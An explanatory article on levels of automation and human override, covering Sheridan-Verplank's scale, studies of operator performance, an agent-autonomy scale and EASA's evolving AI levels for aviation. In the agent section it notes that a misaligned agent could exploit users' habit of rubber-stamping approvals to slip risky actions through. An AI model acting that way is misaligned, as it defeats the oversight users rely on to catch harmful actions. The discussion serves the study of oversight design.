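# Levels of automation in human-AI interaction, and when a system may act without human override

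## Automation levels and what it means to override a machine

A level of automation is a rank that describes how much of a task a machine performs and how much it leaves to a person. A home thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on when it falls below a set value, without anyone's approval. A person in the house can stop it by turning the dial down. The person who uses or supervises a system while it runs is its operator, and an override is an act by which the operator prevents, interrupts or replaces the system's action.

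An override is effective if a real operator can recognise the need for it and carry it out in the time available. Having a dial on a thermostat is not enough, because somebody has to notice that the house is getting too hot and reach the dial before the heat does any harm. This is rarely a problem with thermostats, since rooms warm slowly. In an aircraft close to the ground, the operator may have a few seconds to act and may be unconscious.

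Several industries now rank their machines by level of automation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ranks AI in aviation, and the engineering association SAE ranks automated cars. Much of the interest in these rankings comes from concern about human oversight, meaning a person's ability to understand, monitor, override and stop a system in use. The hard cases are at the top of the scales, where a machine makes decisions that its operator cannot override, and somebody has to judge whether it should ever be allowed to.

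### Ten levels and a disappearing veto

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They reviewed how operators handle the manipulators and sensors of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and how the degree of automation affects the job. Sheridan recalls in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that people then tended to think a system was either automated or not, and that the levels were meant to counter this. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the scale in a shorter form. The middle column below has their wording, and the right-hand column has its implications.

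| Level | The computer ... | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | offers no assistance: human must take all decisions and actions | nothing happens |
| 2 | offers a complete set of decision/action alternatives | nothing happens |
| 3 | narrows the selection down to a few | nothing happens |
| 4 | suggests one alternative | nothing happens |
| 5 | executes that suggestion if the human approves | nothing happens |
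| 6 | allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution | the computer acts when the time is up |
| 7 | executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human | the computer acts |
| 8 | informs the human only if asked | the computer acts |
| 9 | informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to | the computer acts |
| 10 | decides everything, acts autonomously, ignoring the human | the computer acts |

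Level 6 is the highest level at which the operator can veto an action. The operator has a moment to refuse before the machine acts, whereas a level 7 machine informs the operator only afterwards. A level 5 machine needs the operator's approval, so it takes no action if the operator has fainted. In the same situation a level 6 machine would go ahead, because it needs only the absence of a refusal. A designer who wants a machine to carry on without its operator therefore needs at least level 6, and at level 6 a conscious operator can still refuse.

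From level 7 upward, the levels differ mainly in what the operator learns rather than in what the operator can do. This still affects overrides, because people do not object to actions they have not heard about. An operator at level 9 may have a working stop button and no reason to press it.

The scale does not show whether a person can stop an action once it has begun. The veto at level 6 applies before execution. A thermostat belongs at level 7 or above because it gives no warning, yet anyone can turn it down ten minutes into a heating cycle. An email program that sends a scheduled message may sit at the same level, but nobody can call the message back. Anyone who wants to know what an operator can still do has to ask separately about the time before, during and after the action.

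### Four stages of a task

The ten levels describe how a decision is made, but machines also help earlier, by gathering and sorting information, and later, by carrying out the decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages, each of which can have a different level of automation. In information acquisition, the machine senses its surroundings and filters the data. In information analysis, it combines the data into an assessment, such as a diagnosis or a forecast. Decision and action selection means choosing what to do, and action implementation means carrying out that choice.

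Satellite navigation in an ordinary car comes out very unevenly on these four stages:

- **Information acquisition: high.** The device picks up satellite signals and traffic reports with no help from the driver.
- **Information analysis: high.** It works out where the car is, compares routes and predicts the time of arrival.
- **Decision and action selection: level 3 or 4.** It offers a few routes, or one. Some navigation apps climb to level 6 in the middle of a journey, when they announce a faster route and switch to it unless the driver declines within a few seconds.
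- **Action implementation: level 1.** The driver steers.

A single automation level for the whole device would be almost meaningless. The breakdown by stage also shows where a person can override the device. A driver can overrule the navigation without a button by turning the other way, because whoever controls the last stage can reject the output of the earlier ones. The device's choice of what information to show is harder to overrule, because if it filters out a road closure notice, the driver doesn't know there is anything to disagree with.

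### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about automation often use looser terms, in which the loop is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, as at levels 1 to 5, the machine cannot act until a person does something, such as choosing an option or giving approval. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. This describes level 6 and any higher level at which the operator can stop an action under way. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and no one can intervene.

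Distance can make it impractical for people to direct a system as it works. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of NASA's Remote Agent, software for directing uncrewed spacecraft on distant planetary missions. NASA built it to work without people in the loop because signals to and from Earth take so long that a spacecraft waiting for instructions would have responded too late to urgent problems and missed unexpected chances for science.

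Psychologists who study operators use "out of the loop" in a different sense, which is easy to confuse with the first. They mean that the operator has lost track of what the machine is doing. Such an operator may be sitting at the controls with full authority to intervene, and so be formally "on the loop", but is in no state to take over.

### Three ways a decision can be non-overridable

A non-overridable decision is one that the operator cannot stop. The word covers three quite different situations, all of which occur with thermostats.

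Sometimes the people affected by a machine have no control for overriding it. In many offices the thermostat sits behind a locked cover or has no dial, and the people in the room can only open a window. The building manager may well have a control elsewhere, so whether a decision can be overridden can depend on the person.

Sometimes a system has a manual control but runs against its setting. Many heating systems have frost protection, which fires the boiler when the temperature falls to a few degrees above freezing, even if somebody has switched the heating off. The designers decided that burst pipes were worse than an unwanted hour of heating. Because the switch works normally the rest of the time, an operator may be surprised to find that it has limits.

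Sometimes a control exists and the system would respond to it, but nobody is able to use it, for example because the family is on holiday or asleep. In a cockpit, this can happen through incapacitation, an operator's loss of the ability to perform the task, for example from unconsciousness, illness or lack of oxygen. A healthy operator can also be unable to intervene in time if the machine acts faster than a person can react, or if the command takes an hour to arrive.

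The distinction matters because each problem has a different remedy. An engineer can add a missing control. When a system disregards a control, that reflects a judgement about whose decision should prevail, which people can dispute and reverse. If nobody can use the control, adding another won't help, but a second person, a slower machine, or a machine that does something sensible by itself might. An inspector who checks only whether an override exists will not distinguish between an alert pilot and an unconscious one.

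### What reliable automation does to its operators

Many operators are awake and at their posts but badly prepared to take over. Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tried to measure how much the degree of automation contributes to this problem. They gathered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within a stage, took on a later stage or covered more stages. None of the experiments compared a high level of automation at an early stage with a low level at a late one, which was fortunate because the team saw no defensible way to rank such a pair.

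Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by level of automation, with fully manual work at zero. They also ranked them by outcome, treating two conditions as tied unless they differed by a statistically significant amount. They then computed Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, which ranges from −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other to +1 when they match exactly. They averaged the taus across experiments.

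When the automation worked, more of it was associated with better performance on the main task (average tau of +0.51 over 16 experiments). When it failed and operators had to do the task by hand, more automation was associated with worse performance (−0.34 over nine experiments). More automation was also associated with poorer situation awareness, which is operators' grasp of what the system and its surroundings are doing (−0.29 over 11 experiments).

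The evidence on workload is weaker. Operators rated their own workload somewhat lower as automation rose (−0.24 over 12 experiments), but ratings rose sharply in two of the experiments, and the test statistic of −1.28 did not reach the team's critical value of −1.36.

The team call the overall pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that the higher they are, the farther they fall. They also looked for where manual performance after a breakdown gets worse, and their best candidate was the line between analysing information and selecting an action. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of that line, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown.

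The second number is striking but rests on little evidence. Judging by the results for the individual experiments, only two of the six measured manual performance after a breakdown. The team's plausible explanation is that people keep a working picture of the situation when they choose the actions themselves, but not when they watch a machine choose. The team advises designers who worry about breakdowns to keep operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions. It also rejects the idea that a medium degree of automation is best, because in its data each increase in automation seemed to improve routine performance but worsen recovery from breakdowns.

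If the effect is real, it makes overrides less reliable, because operators of highly automated systems perform worst when the machine is going wrong, which is when they need the override.

### The quarrel over levels

Most participants in those experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) draw on some twenty years of simulator research on complex industrial plants and regard this as a serious weakness. They selected the four experiments with other participants, including air traffic controllers and airline pilots, and added one of their own with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. More automation was associated with much better routine performance in one of these five experiments, much worse performance in another, and no difference in the remaining three. In their own experiment, situation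 awareness rose with automation, whereas under the lumberjack effect it should fall.

This considerably weakens the claim that levels predict how professionals will perform, but it does less to weaken the claim about breakdowns. Only one of the five experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and it found no effect, so professionals had barely been tested on the point that matters most for overrides. Jamieson and Skraaning have since run another experiment with trained professionals in a highly realistic setting, which they consider a proper test. Researchers on the other side of the dispute welcomed the effort but noted that the same factors often appear as potential causes in aviation accident and incident reports.

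Jamieson and Skraaning's other evidence comes from people who had tried to use levels at work. A working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration found in 2013 that several airlines had first trained their pilots with rigid definitions of levels. But pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer on and off independently, and the many possible combinations can't be ranked in a single order. After experience with the levels, the airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots pick whatever combination suited the situation. In oil drilling, a technical group spent five or six meetings on level scales, but when its speaker asked at a 2014 workshop whether anyone in the room found them useful, nobody did.

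Bradshaw and colleagues object to a single scale because, in their view, the word autonomy conflates self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to cope by itself, with self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A machine can have plenty of one and little of the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more than their controllers let them do, but a mistake would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers directed them in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is giving a machine freedom in a situation it cannot handle.

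They also point out that a mission consists of many functions running at once, each with its own division of labour between human and computer, so a whole vehicle does not operate at one level. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, had already recommended that the department stop debating definitions of levels.

David Kaber defended level scales in a paper on their assumptions, which opened a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he agreed that individual experiments conflict and that research needs to move out of artificial settings. He still wanted to keep the scales, arguing that they are handy, that nobody has a suitable replacement, and that the car industry's adoption of levels is a sign that they are useful. He proposed adding more detail about how people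 respond at each level. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that decades of refinement have not made the predictions reliable, and that the lack of an alternative is no reason to keep a theory that fails.

In his later slides, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), Kaber gives the scales a fairly modest role. He assigns the original levels to the early concept phase of a project, when designers sketch who could do what, and his more detailed version to the design phase. For testing and operation, he uses other people's methods. He also describes how divided the contributors to the special issue were. In his summary, one contributor, Cummings, saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems.

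Mica Endsley, whose work on situation awareness underlies much of this research, takes a middle position. She thinks levels are useful but wants them inside a larger model, where the level is one design choice alongside others such as the interface. Her main worry is a problem that no choice of level removes. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) she describes an automation conundrum: as designers make a system more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware and less likely to take over successfully when needed. Her slides on *Situation awareness and the future of automation* list causes including lapses of vigilance, misplaced trust, poorer feedback from the machine and the passivity of watching.

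Sheridan defended the scale by saying that people had expected too much of it. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote him as writing in 2018 that levels were never intended as "a prescription for designing automation". That seems right, but a scale can still usefully record whether an operator has a veto. We need experiments and accident reports to judge whether a tired pilot will notice the need for the veto and use it in time, and that evidence is patchier than a table of levels might suggest.

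### A scale for software agents

Researchers also rank AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, such as browsing the web, running code or filling in forms. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks them by the role left to the user. Its example is a single agent, with the same model and tools at every level, whose user asks for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. How much the user has to do and is able to do changes from level to level. The paper uses "operator" only for the lowest level, where the user directs most of the work.

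| Level and user's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can stop or change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | suggests searches, summarises reports when asked | everything: the agent does not act without being invoked or approved |
| 2. Collaborator | drafts a plan and shares the work | can edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | can pause it and request changes, but may have no means of taking over |
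| 4. Approver | works alone and asks when it meets a blocker or a consequential action | can approve or reject what the agent puts forward |
| 5. Observer | does everything and delivers a finished report | can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice by the developer, separate from what the agent is capable of. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every step has low autonomy, while a simple one that runs calculations in the background all day has a lot. This partly answers the complaint of Bradshaw and colleagues, because the scale ranks agents by their freedom from the user's involvement, and competence is left to other tests. At level 4, a user whose only job is to click "approve" may stop reading, and Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping among the problems that developers still have to solve. They add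 that an agent with aims contrary to the user's could exploit this inattention to get risky actions approved.

They propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and they sketch a way to determine it. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it succeeds, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, the tester helps a little more in each round until it passes, and the amount of help determines the level. This fits awkwardly with the rest of the proposal, because the test measures how much help the agent needs, while the levels are supposed to describe how much control the developer has left to the user. An agent that can finish every task alone would be rated level 5 even if its developer had given the user a button to take over at any moment.

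Other authors have quickly adopted the scale, with some loss of detail. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets it beside an older scale by Morris and colleagues, in which the role names describe the AI. A "consultant" in the older scale is a machine that waits for a human to call on it, while in the newer one it is a human whom the machine consults. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the five levels and traces them to Sheridan and Verplank. Its one-line description of level 5 gives the user only the ability to monitor and omits the off-switch, the one override that Feng and colleagues kept at that level.

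The observer's only override is the off-switch. Individual decisions are non-overridable because the observer has no control for correcting a step, redirecting the agent or vetoing a single action. The off-switch stops all of the agent's activity, including useful work, and cannot undo anything already done. For example, if the agent sends a confidential file to the wrong address, the observer can prevent a second mistake by ending the whole task, but only if someone is reading the log.

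## The European aviation ladder, from assistance to advanced automation

Developers of software agents can choose whether to use the scale of Feng and colleagues. In European aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets the scale, and a system's rank affects how much evidence a company must produce before the system goes into service. EASA certifies aircraft designs and drafts safety rules for airliners, air traffic control, airports and drones.

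EASA set up an internal AI task force in October 2018, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023). In the first version of that roadmap, EASA (2020) called autonomous flight the "holy grail", but most of the uses it foresaw were more modest. It expected machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, to help detect ice, work out how much fuel is in a tank or advise a busy crew on whether to divert.

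EASA classifies AI systems by their relation to the operator, whom it calls the end user, rather than by technique or type of aircraft. In the second issue of its Concept Paper, a non-binding guidance document from March 2024, EASA explains that this follows the industry's plans. Most companies intended to start with software that assists people, move on to software that works alongside them, and only then seek more autonomy for the machine. The scheme also has to serve all of aviation. A pilot, an air traffic controller and a mechanic checking a wing for corrosion use very different software, but in each case one can tell whether the person or the machine makes the decision.

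### The rungs

The 2024 Concept Paper sets out six levels, from 1A to 3B. EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0 below them in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The table shows Level 3 as a single row.

| Level | Who decides | Who acts | Who can override | Who is accountable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Information with no link to a decision | no decision involved | no action involved | nothing to override | nobody's role changes | estimating a flight's emissions for the record |
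| 1A. Augmentation | operator | operator | operator can disregard the information | operator | predicting how fast an aircraft will climb |
| 1B. Assistance with decisions | operator, with options from the system | operator | operator can disregard the options | operator | suggesting a radio frequency to a pilot |
| 2A. Cooperation | operator, or the system under the operator's direction | system | operator, at any time | operator | an automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
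| 2B. Collaboration | both, and the system takes some decisions without approval | both | operator, at any time | operator | a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3. Advanced automation | system | system | a remote operator after an alert (3A) or nobody (3B) | unsettled | a fleet of drones under one supervisor (3A) |

Level 0 covers software that gathers and analyses information but has no direct contact with an operator and no link to a decision. EASA's list of use cases includes software that estimates engine thrust and emissions, which would fit Level 0 as long as the figures are recorded and nobody uses them to plan flights.

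At Level 1 the operator makes every decision. Level 1A covers help with information, from sorting it to predicting what will happen next. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) presents a 1A tool for safety analysts. A language model drafts scenarios of what might go wrong, based on a collection of aviation incident reports, and an expert reviews each one before it enters any document that matters for certification. The tool fits 1A because a hazard scenario is information, whereas a 1B tool would recommend what to do about the hazard. The paper emphasizes the expert review when justifying the low rank, but this is a weaker reason, since an expert could also review the output of a 1B tool.

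A Level 2 system can act and may also decide. In cooperation (2A), it helps the operator reach the operator's goal and keeps to a division of tasks that its designers fixed in advance. The division can vary with the phase of flight. For example, a system that manages altitude might control only the speed during the cruise, but both the speed and the flaps during the initial climb. In collaboration (2B), the operator and the system pursue a shared goal, exchange information about the situation and can reassign tasks as they go. EASA describes them as sharing situation awareness, though it concedes that a machine has only a representation of the situation.

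The operator remains accountable throughout Level 2, and EASA sees no need to change current practice there. That seems reasonable at 2A, where the operator can check every decision, but it is harder to defend at 2B. EASA gives the example of a descent in which the system controls speed, using the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot controls attitude and trim and does not interfere with the throttles. The pilot must still be able to override the system at any moment, and will have to answer for what it did. This override may be much less effective in practice than in principle. EASA warned the conference more generally that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic when things go wrong.

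### Conflicting traffic, one feature at a time

Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists conflict detection among the uses of machine learning in air traffic management. A conflict is a pair of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. Changing a hypothetical conflict detector one step at a time can take it through every level of the ladder and show where EASA separates the levels.

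Suppose the software at first runs overnight on recordings of the day's traffic and counts conflicts for an annual statistic. No controller ever interacts with it, so it is at Level 0.

Once the software is connected to a controller's screen, it marks two aircraft that will be too close in eight minutes. The controller works out what to do and radios the pilots. This is Level 1A. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest draft guidance, distinguishes Level 1 from Level 0 by whether an operator is in direct contact with the system. That test is easy to apply here, but harder to apply to software that cleans up radar data before it reaches the screen, because that software affects the controller's decisions without being in contact with the controller.

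If the screen shows the warning and also suggests either turning one aircraft left or having the other descend, the detector is at level 1B, because it helps the controller choose a course of action. A complete list of options, a shortlist and a single suggestion that the controller can accept or amend all count as 1B, although the ten-level scale gave each its own level.

The step from 1A to 1B may matter more than the change of letter suggests. Onnasch and colleagues suspected, on thin evidence, that recovery from breakdowns gets worse at roughly this point. A controller who has spent a year picking from the machine's solutions could well be slower to find one when the suggestions stop. EASA nevertheless describes the operator's authority as "full" at both levels.

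A system might let the controller choose an instruction and then, on a click, send it to the aircraft. EASA puts automatic execution at Level 2A even when a person has made the decision. Its guidance is inconsistent, though, because a note elsewhere allows for automatic action at Level 1 and treats it as irrelevant to the classification. EASA's rule for doubtful cases is to assume the higher level, so this system is at 2A.

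For certain kinds of conflict, the system now picks a solution and transmits it without waiting for the controller to click. This is also 2A, because the controller sees every decision, can check it, and can override every action. EASA's comparable case is an automatic landing in which the system decides to continue but the pilot decides to go around.

Level 2A therefore covers both a design that needs the controller's click, and so stops resolving conflicts if the controller collapses, and a design that carries on without it. The ten-level scale puts the first at level 5 and the second at level 6 or above. Anyone who wants to know whether a 2A system will keep working without its operator has to look at its design.

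**The division of work changes during the shift.** When traffic builds up, the system takes over the conflicts in the northern half of the sector, tells the controller so in ordinary language, and hands them back later. It makes these decisions without asking for approval, which is what EASA means by authority. This authority, the shared picture of the traffic and the real-time reassignment of tasks make it a 2B system. The controller has given up some authority but can still intervene in every action.

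The detector reaches Level 3A when one person supervises several sectors and relies on the system's alerts instead of watching constantly. At Level 2, the operator must be able to intervene in every decision or action, whereas at Level 3A the operator can override the system only when safety requires it. If nobody supervises the detector, it is at Level 3B.

The conflict-detection software could be identical at every level. A poor conflict detector can therefore be classified at a high level, just as a simple agent can on Feng and colleagues' scale.

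### Rules for placing a system

A company that applies to EASA classifies its own system and has to justify the classification. It first lists the operators and the main tasks they will carry out with the system. It then describes how the system will work in practice, including who does what and in which conditions, and breaks the system down into functions before classifying it.

When a system's functions reach different levels, the system takes the highest one. That level is fixed for the life of the design. If a controller temporarily switches the conflict detector from automatic sending to suggestions, it is still a 2A system. EASA avoids the trouble airlines had with rigid levels because it ranks a system by the most it can do, regardless of what it is doing now.

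EASA has companies classify the tasks that a person carries out with the system, so that trivial internal functions don't push it to the top of the ladder. For example, a routine inside the conflict detector might discard false radar echoes thousands of times a minute, and no controller is supposed to oversee it. Classified by itself, the routine would look like unsupervised automation. The rule is sensible, but what counts as a task is open to argument, and a company that wants a lower level has a reason to define tasks broadly.

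The 2024 guidance assigns levels only to systems that contain machine learning. A conventional autopilot gets no level because programmers wrote its rules. Other traditional software gets none either, even if it can act against a pilot's wishes, so a pilot may be unable to override a system that has no AI level.

### How much evidence a system needs

EASA grades AI systems by safety criticality as well as by AI level, because a system's level of authority does not determine how much harm it can cause. A system that only displays information could contribute to a crash if a pilot relied on a wrong display during landing, while a system with plenty of authority over the cabin temperature could do little more than make passengers uncomfortable.

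Aviation engineers have long graded criticality by assurance level. For aircraft equipment, the scale runs from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophic failure, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). Air traffic services use numbered scales on which 1 is the strictest. Stricter levels require developers to check their work more thoroughly for errors.

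Both gradings influence which of EASA's many objectives for AI systems apply to a given system, and how strictly. Every applicant has to describe the system in full and assess its safety, security and ethics, but the other requirements can vary. If the conflict detector moved from 2A to 2B, for instance, the applicant would also have to show that the controller and the system can communicate well enough to share a picture of the traffic and swap tasks. Waller's slides mark some ethics objectives as applying from Level 1 and others only from Level 2.

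Criticality most affects how the software itself is checked. Engineers can trace conventional code back to written requirements, but a trained model's behaviour comes from its data, so tracing works poorly. EASA's substitute is learning assurance, a systematic effort to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the model performs well enough on data it has not seen. For the conflict detector, a developer would have to define the airspace, weather and kinds of traffic in which it will work, then show that the training data represent them. If the training data contain few thunderstorms, good average results are weak evidence of how the detector will perform when a line of storms forces thirty aircraft to change course.

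EASA takes a similar approach to tools used only in the office. It told the September conference that a tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but that a tool people rely on without such checks should qualify to a standard that matches the risk. The hazard-scenario tool would therefore probably not need qualification, as long as the experts actually examine each scenario and keep doing so.

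### The most critical items

In 2024 EASA announced that it would initially refuse machine learning in items at assurance levels A and B, and at the corresponding top levels for air traffic services. It would accept unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, only in items around level D. It also excluded models that keep learning in service, so a model has to be frozen when EASA approves it.

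The refusal depends on the level the machine-learning part needs, not on the system's place on the ladder. Even a 1A display is unacceptable if its machine-learning part needs level B, while a 2B system with a part at level C could be acceptable. EASA set this limit because it has little experience with its own guidance, and because nobody has yet settled how a developer could demonstrate compliance with some of the hardest objectives.

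Designers of conventional systems can sometimes justify a lower assurance level for one component by adding an independent component that guards against its errors. EASA does not allow this reduction for items inside the part of a system that contains machine learning, so designers cannot use it to get around the limit.

EASA promised to revisit the limit once it had gained experience. On 3 June 2026, it released a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper, open for comment until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicitly stated knowledge). Neither the announcement (EASA, 2026) nor EASA's September conference paper mentions lifting the limit. The limit most likely still holds, at least until EASA finalises the new issue.

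The 2024 limit may soon be relaxed, however. According to mefby, the draft would let a system drop one assurance level if it demonstrably makes operations safer overall. A dedicated board at EASA would judge each case, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. The idea has some merit, because certification has traditionally counted the harm a system might do when it fails but not the accidents it prevents. If the final rules permit a drop from level B to level C, an item just outside the 2024 limit could use machine learning. A net benefit will be hard to prove before the system has flown much, and mefby reports that the draft allows "shadow operations", trial runs that collect data from real conditions.

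### Proposed rules and a slipping timetable

The Concept Papers describe what EASA expects, but they are not binding. EASA published its first proposal for formal AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for data-driven systems at Levels 1 and 2, but not Level 3.

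The public consultation stayed open for comments until March 2026, longer than the three months reported in Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. As of 10 September, EASA had not published its responses to the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation, such as aerodromes. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that it was expected in 2026, but it had not appeared by September.

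The original timetable now looks optimistic. In its 2020 roadmap, EASA expected autonomous commercial flight from 2035. In the first issue of the Concept Paper, published in December 2021, it expected to publish guidance on Levels 2 and 3 within three years. The Level 2 guidance arrived on time, in March 2024, but the Level 3 guidance appeared about a year and a half late, and only as a draft. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reported that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, considered the framework ready for a first Level 1 certification in 2025. Even on that schedule, the first system at Level 1, the lowest level with an operator, would be certified only ten years before autonomous commercial flight was due to begin.

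An eighteen-month delay does not rule out 2035, and the machines may well be capable enough by then. EASA's limit on critical items is a harder obstacle. An airliner with no pilot would need software to handle emergencies in which a mistake could destroy the aircraft, and EASA has so far excluded machine learning from such functions. A manufacturer could try to use conventional software for them and keep machine learning for less critical work, but much of the hope for autonomous flight was that machine learning would do what conventional software could not.

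Most of the systems that developers now bring to EASA are much less ambitious. At its AI conference in September 2026, EASA presented ten finalists chosen from 50 submissions. One was a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise information and compare options, which would put it at level 1B. Kairós said that "the pilot remains the decision-maker", a description that would have fit the lower half of the ladder at any time since 2020.

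## Level 3: decisions a person can override and decisions nobody supervises

At Level 3, advanced automation, a system has full authority to decide and act, either with a person in reserve (3A) or without one (3B). Since 2021 EASA has distinguished 3A from 3B in two ways, by whether an operator can override the system and by whether an operator is present. The two usually coincide, but EU law seems to be stricter about requiring a person to be present than about requiring that the person be able to override the system.

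### How the wording changed

EASA's first roadmap, from February 2020, had a single Level 3 for a "more autonomous machine", although EASA expected companies to fly autonomous aircraft first under human supervision and later without it. Aviation Today (2020) reported that the proposed levels depended on the degree of human oversight.

The division appeared in 2021. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* describes it in a draft that was open for comment until 30 June, and EASA kept it in the Concept Paper it published that December. These are the key words of each version since then:

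| Version | Level 3A | Level 3B | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, December 2021 | "overridable by the human" | "non-overridable decisions and actions" | whether an operator is able to override |
| Draft Concept Paper, February 2023 | "overridable" in a figure, "supervised" in a table | "non-overridable" in the figure, "non-supervised" in the table | whether an operator is able to override |
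| Roadmap 2.0, May 2023 | "overridable by the human" | "non-overridable", for example "to support safety upon loss of human oversight" | possibly, a loss of human oversight |
| Concept Paper, March 2024 | "safeguarded by the human" | "non-supervised" | whether an operator is present |
| Draft Concept Paper, June 2026 | operator "remotely present" | operator "not present" | whether an operator is present |

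In 2021, EASA defined an overridable system, which it called "more autonomous AI", as one that a person supervises and can override when safety or security requires it, for instance after an alert. With a non-overridable system, which it called "fully autonomous AI", the human "has no capability to override" the system's operations.

EASA's February 2023 draft used the old and new vocabulary side by side and still separated 3A from 3B by the operator's ability to override. Three months later, in its second roadmap, EASA returned to "overridable" and "non-overridable" and added the example of a drone that loses its communication and control link. The example is useful because earlier versions had not explained what a non-overridable decision might be for. However, it covers only one of the three ways a decision can be non-overridable, where a control exists but nobody is able to use it. EASA's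 definitions don't distinguish this case from a missing control or a system that disregards its operator.

In March 2024, EASA dropped "overridable" from its descriptions of Level 3 and made the operator's presence the dividing line. It also moved the label "supervised" from 3A in the 2023 draft to 2B in the 2024 paper and called 3A systems "safeguarded" instead, so what a label means depends on which edition it comes from.

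### Watching a machine and being able to stop it

EASA's 2024 definition of non-supervised automation is that no operator is involved "and therefore there is no capability to override" the system. This inference is doubtful, because people often leave machines running unattended but can still switch them off, and they also watch many machines they cannot stop.

The table below has an imagined system for each combination. All four use machine learning and have full authority over their task.

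| | An operator can stop it | No operator can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **An operator is watching** | **Cargo drones.** One person supervises twelve drones, gets an alert when a drone is in trouble and can order it to land. | **Drone parachute.** A supervisor sees live video from a delivery drone. If the drone detects an engine failure it fires a parachute, and the supervisor has no control for preventing this. |
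| **Nobody is watching** | **Runway robot.** A robot searches a closed runway for debris at night. Its operator is at home watching a film and could stop it from a phone. | **Weather glider.** A glider takes measurements over the ocean. It has no radio receiver, and nobody hears from it until it lands. |

The cargo drones are at 3A and the glider is at 3B under both tests. The robot is at 3A under the 2021 test because its operator can stop it, but at 3B under the 2024 test because no operator takes part in its work. The parachute moves from 3B under the 2021 test, because nobody can stop it, to 3A under the 2024 test, because a supervisor is present.

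However, the parachute fits 3A badly. EASA's 2024 definition of safeguarded automation includes an ability to override "selected decisions and actions" when safety or security requires it, and the supervisor cannot override anything the parachute does. The company could reasonably reply that EASA wants it to classify the whole task of delivering parcels, and that the supervisor can override the drone's choice of route and landing site. The drone, including its parachute, would then qualify as 3A. If in doubt, the company would have to assume 3B.

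A 3A system can therefore make some decisions that nobody can override, as long as its operator can override others. Readers who remember the 2021 wording may miss this and take "3A" to mean that a person can always stop the machine.

Neither test is enough to establish whether an override is effective. An inspector could apply the 2021 test in a workshop by checking that the system has a working control. The runway robot would pass, even though its operator might not learn of a problem until the next morning. The 2024 test depends on staffing and procedures, and the parachute would pass because somebody watches it open. A regulator would have to check the control, the staffing, and whether the operator would notice a problem in time.

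The change also matters for systems that lose their operator only occasionally. Consider a drone that is under its operator's control on 999 flights out of 1,000 but selects its own landing site if the link fails. EASA ranks a system by the most it can do, so under the May 2023 wording the drone would probably count as 3B on every flight. The 2024 wording makes it easier to argue for 3A, because an operator normally takes part in the flight. 3A seems a fairer description of the drone, but it gives less information about what happens when the link fails.

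### Depending on an alert

In its 2023 draft, EASA called the operator's role at Level 3A passive monitoring, meaning that the system is in control and the operator can take back some or all authority depending on events. Its 2024 paper describes the operator's authority as "limited, upon alerting".

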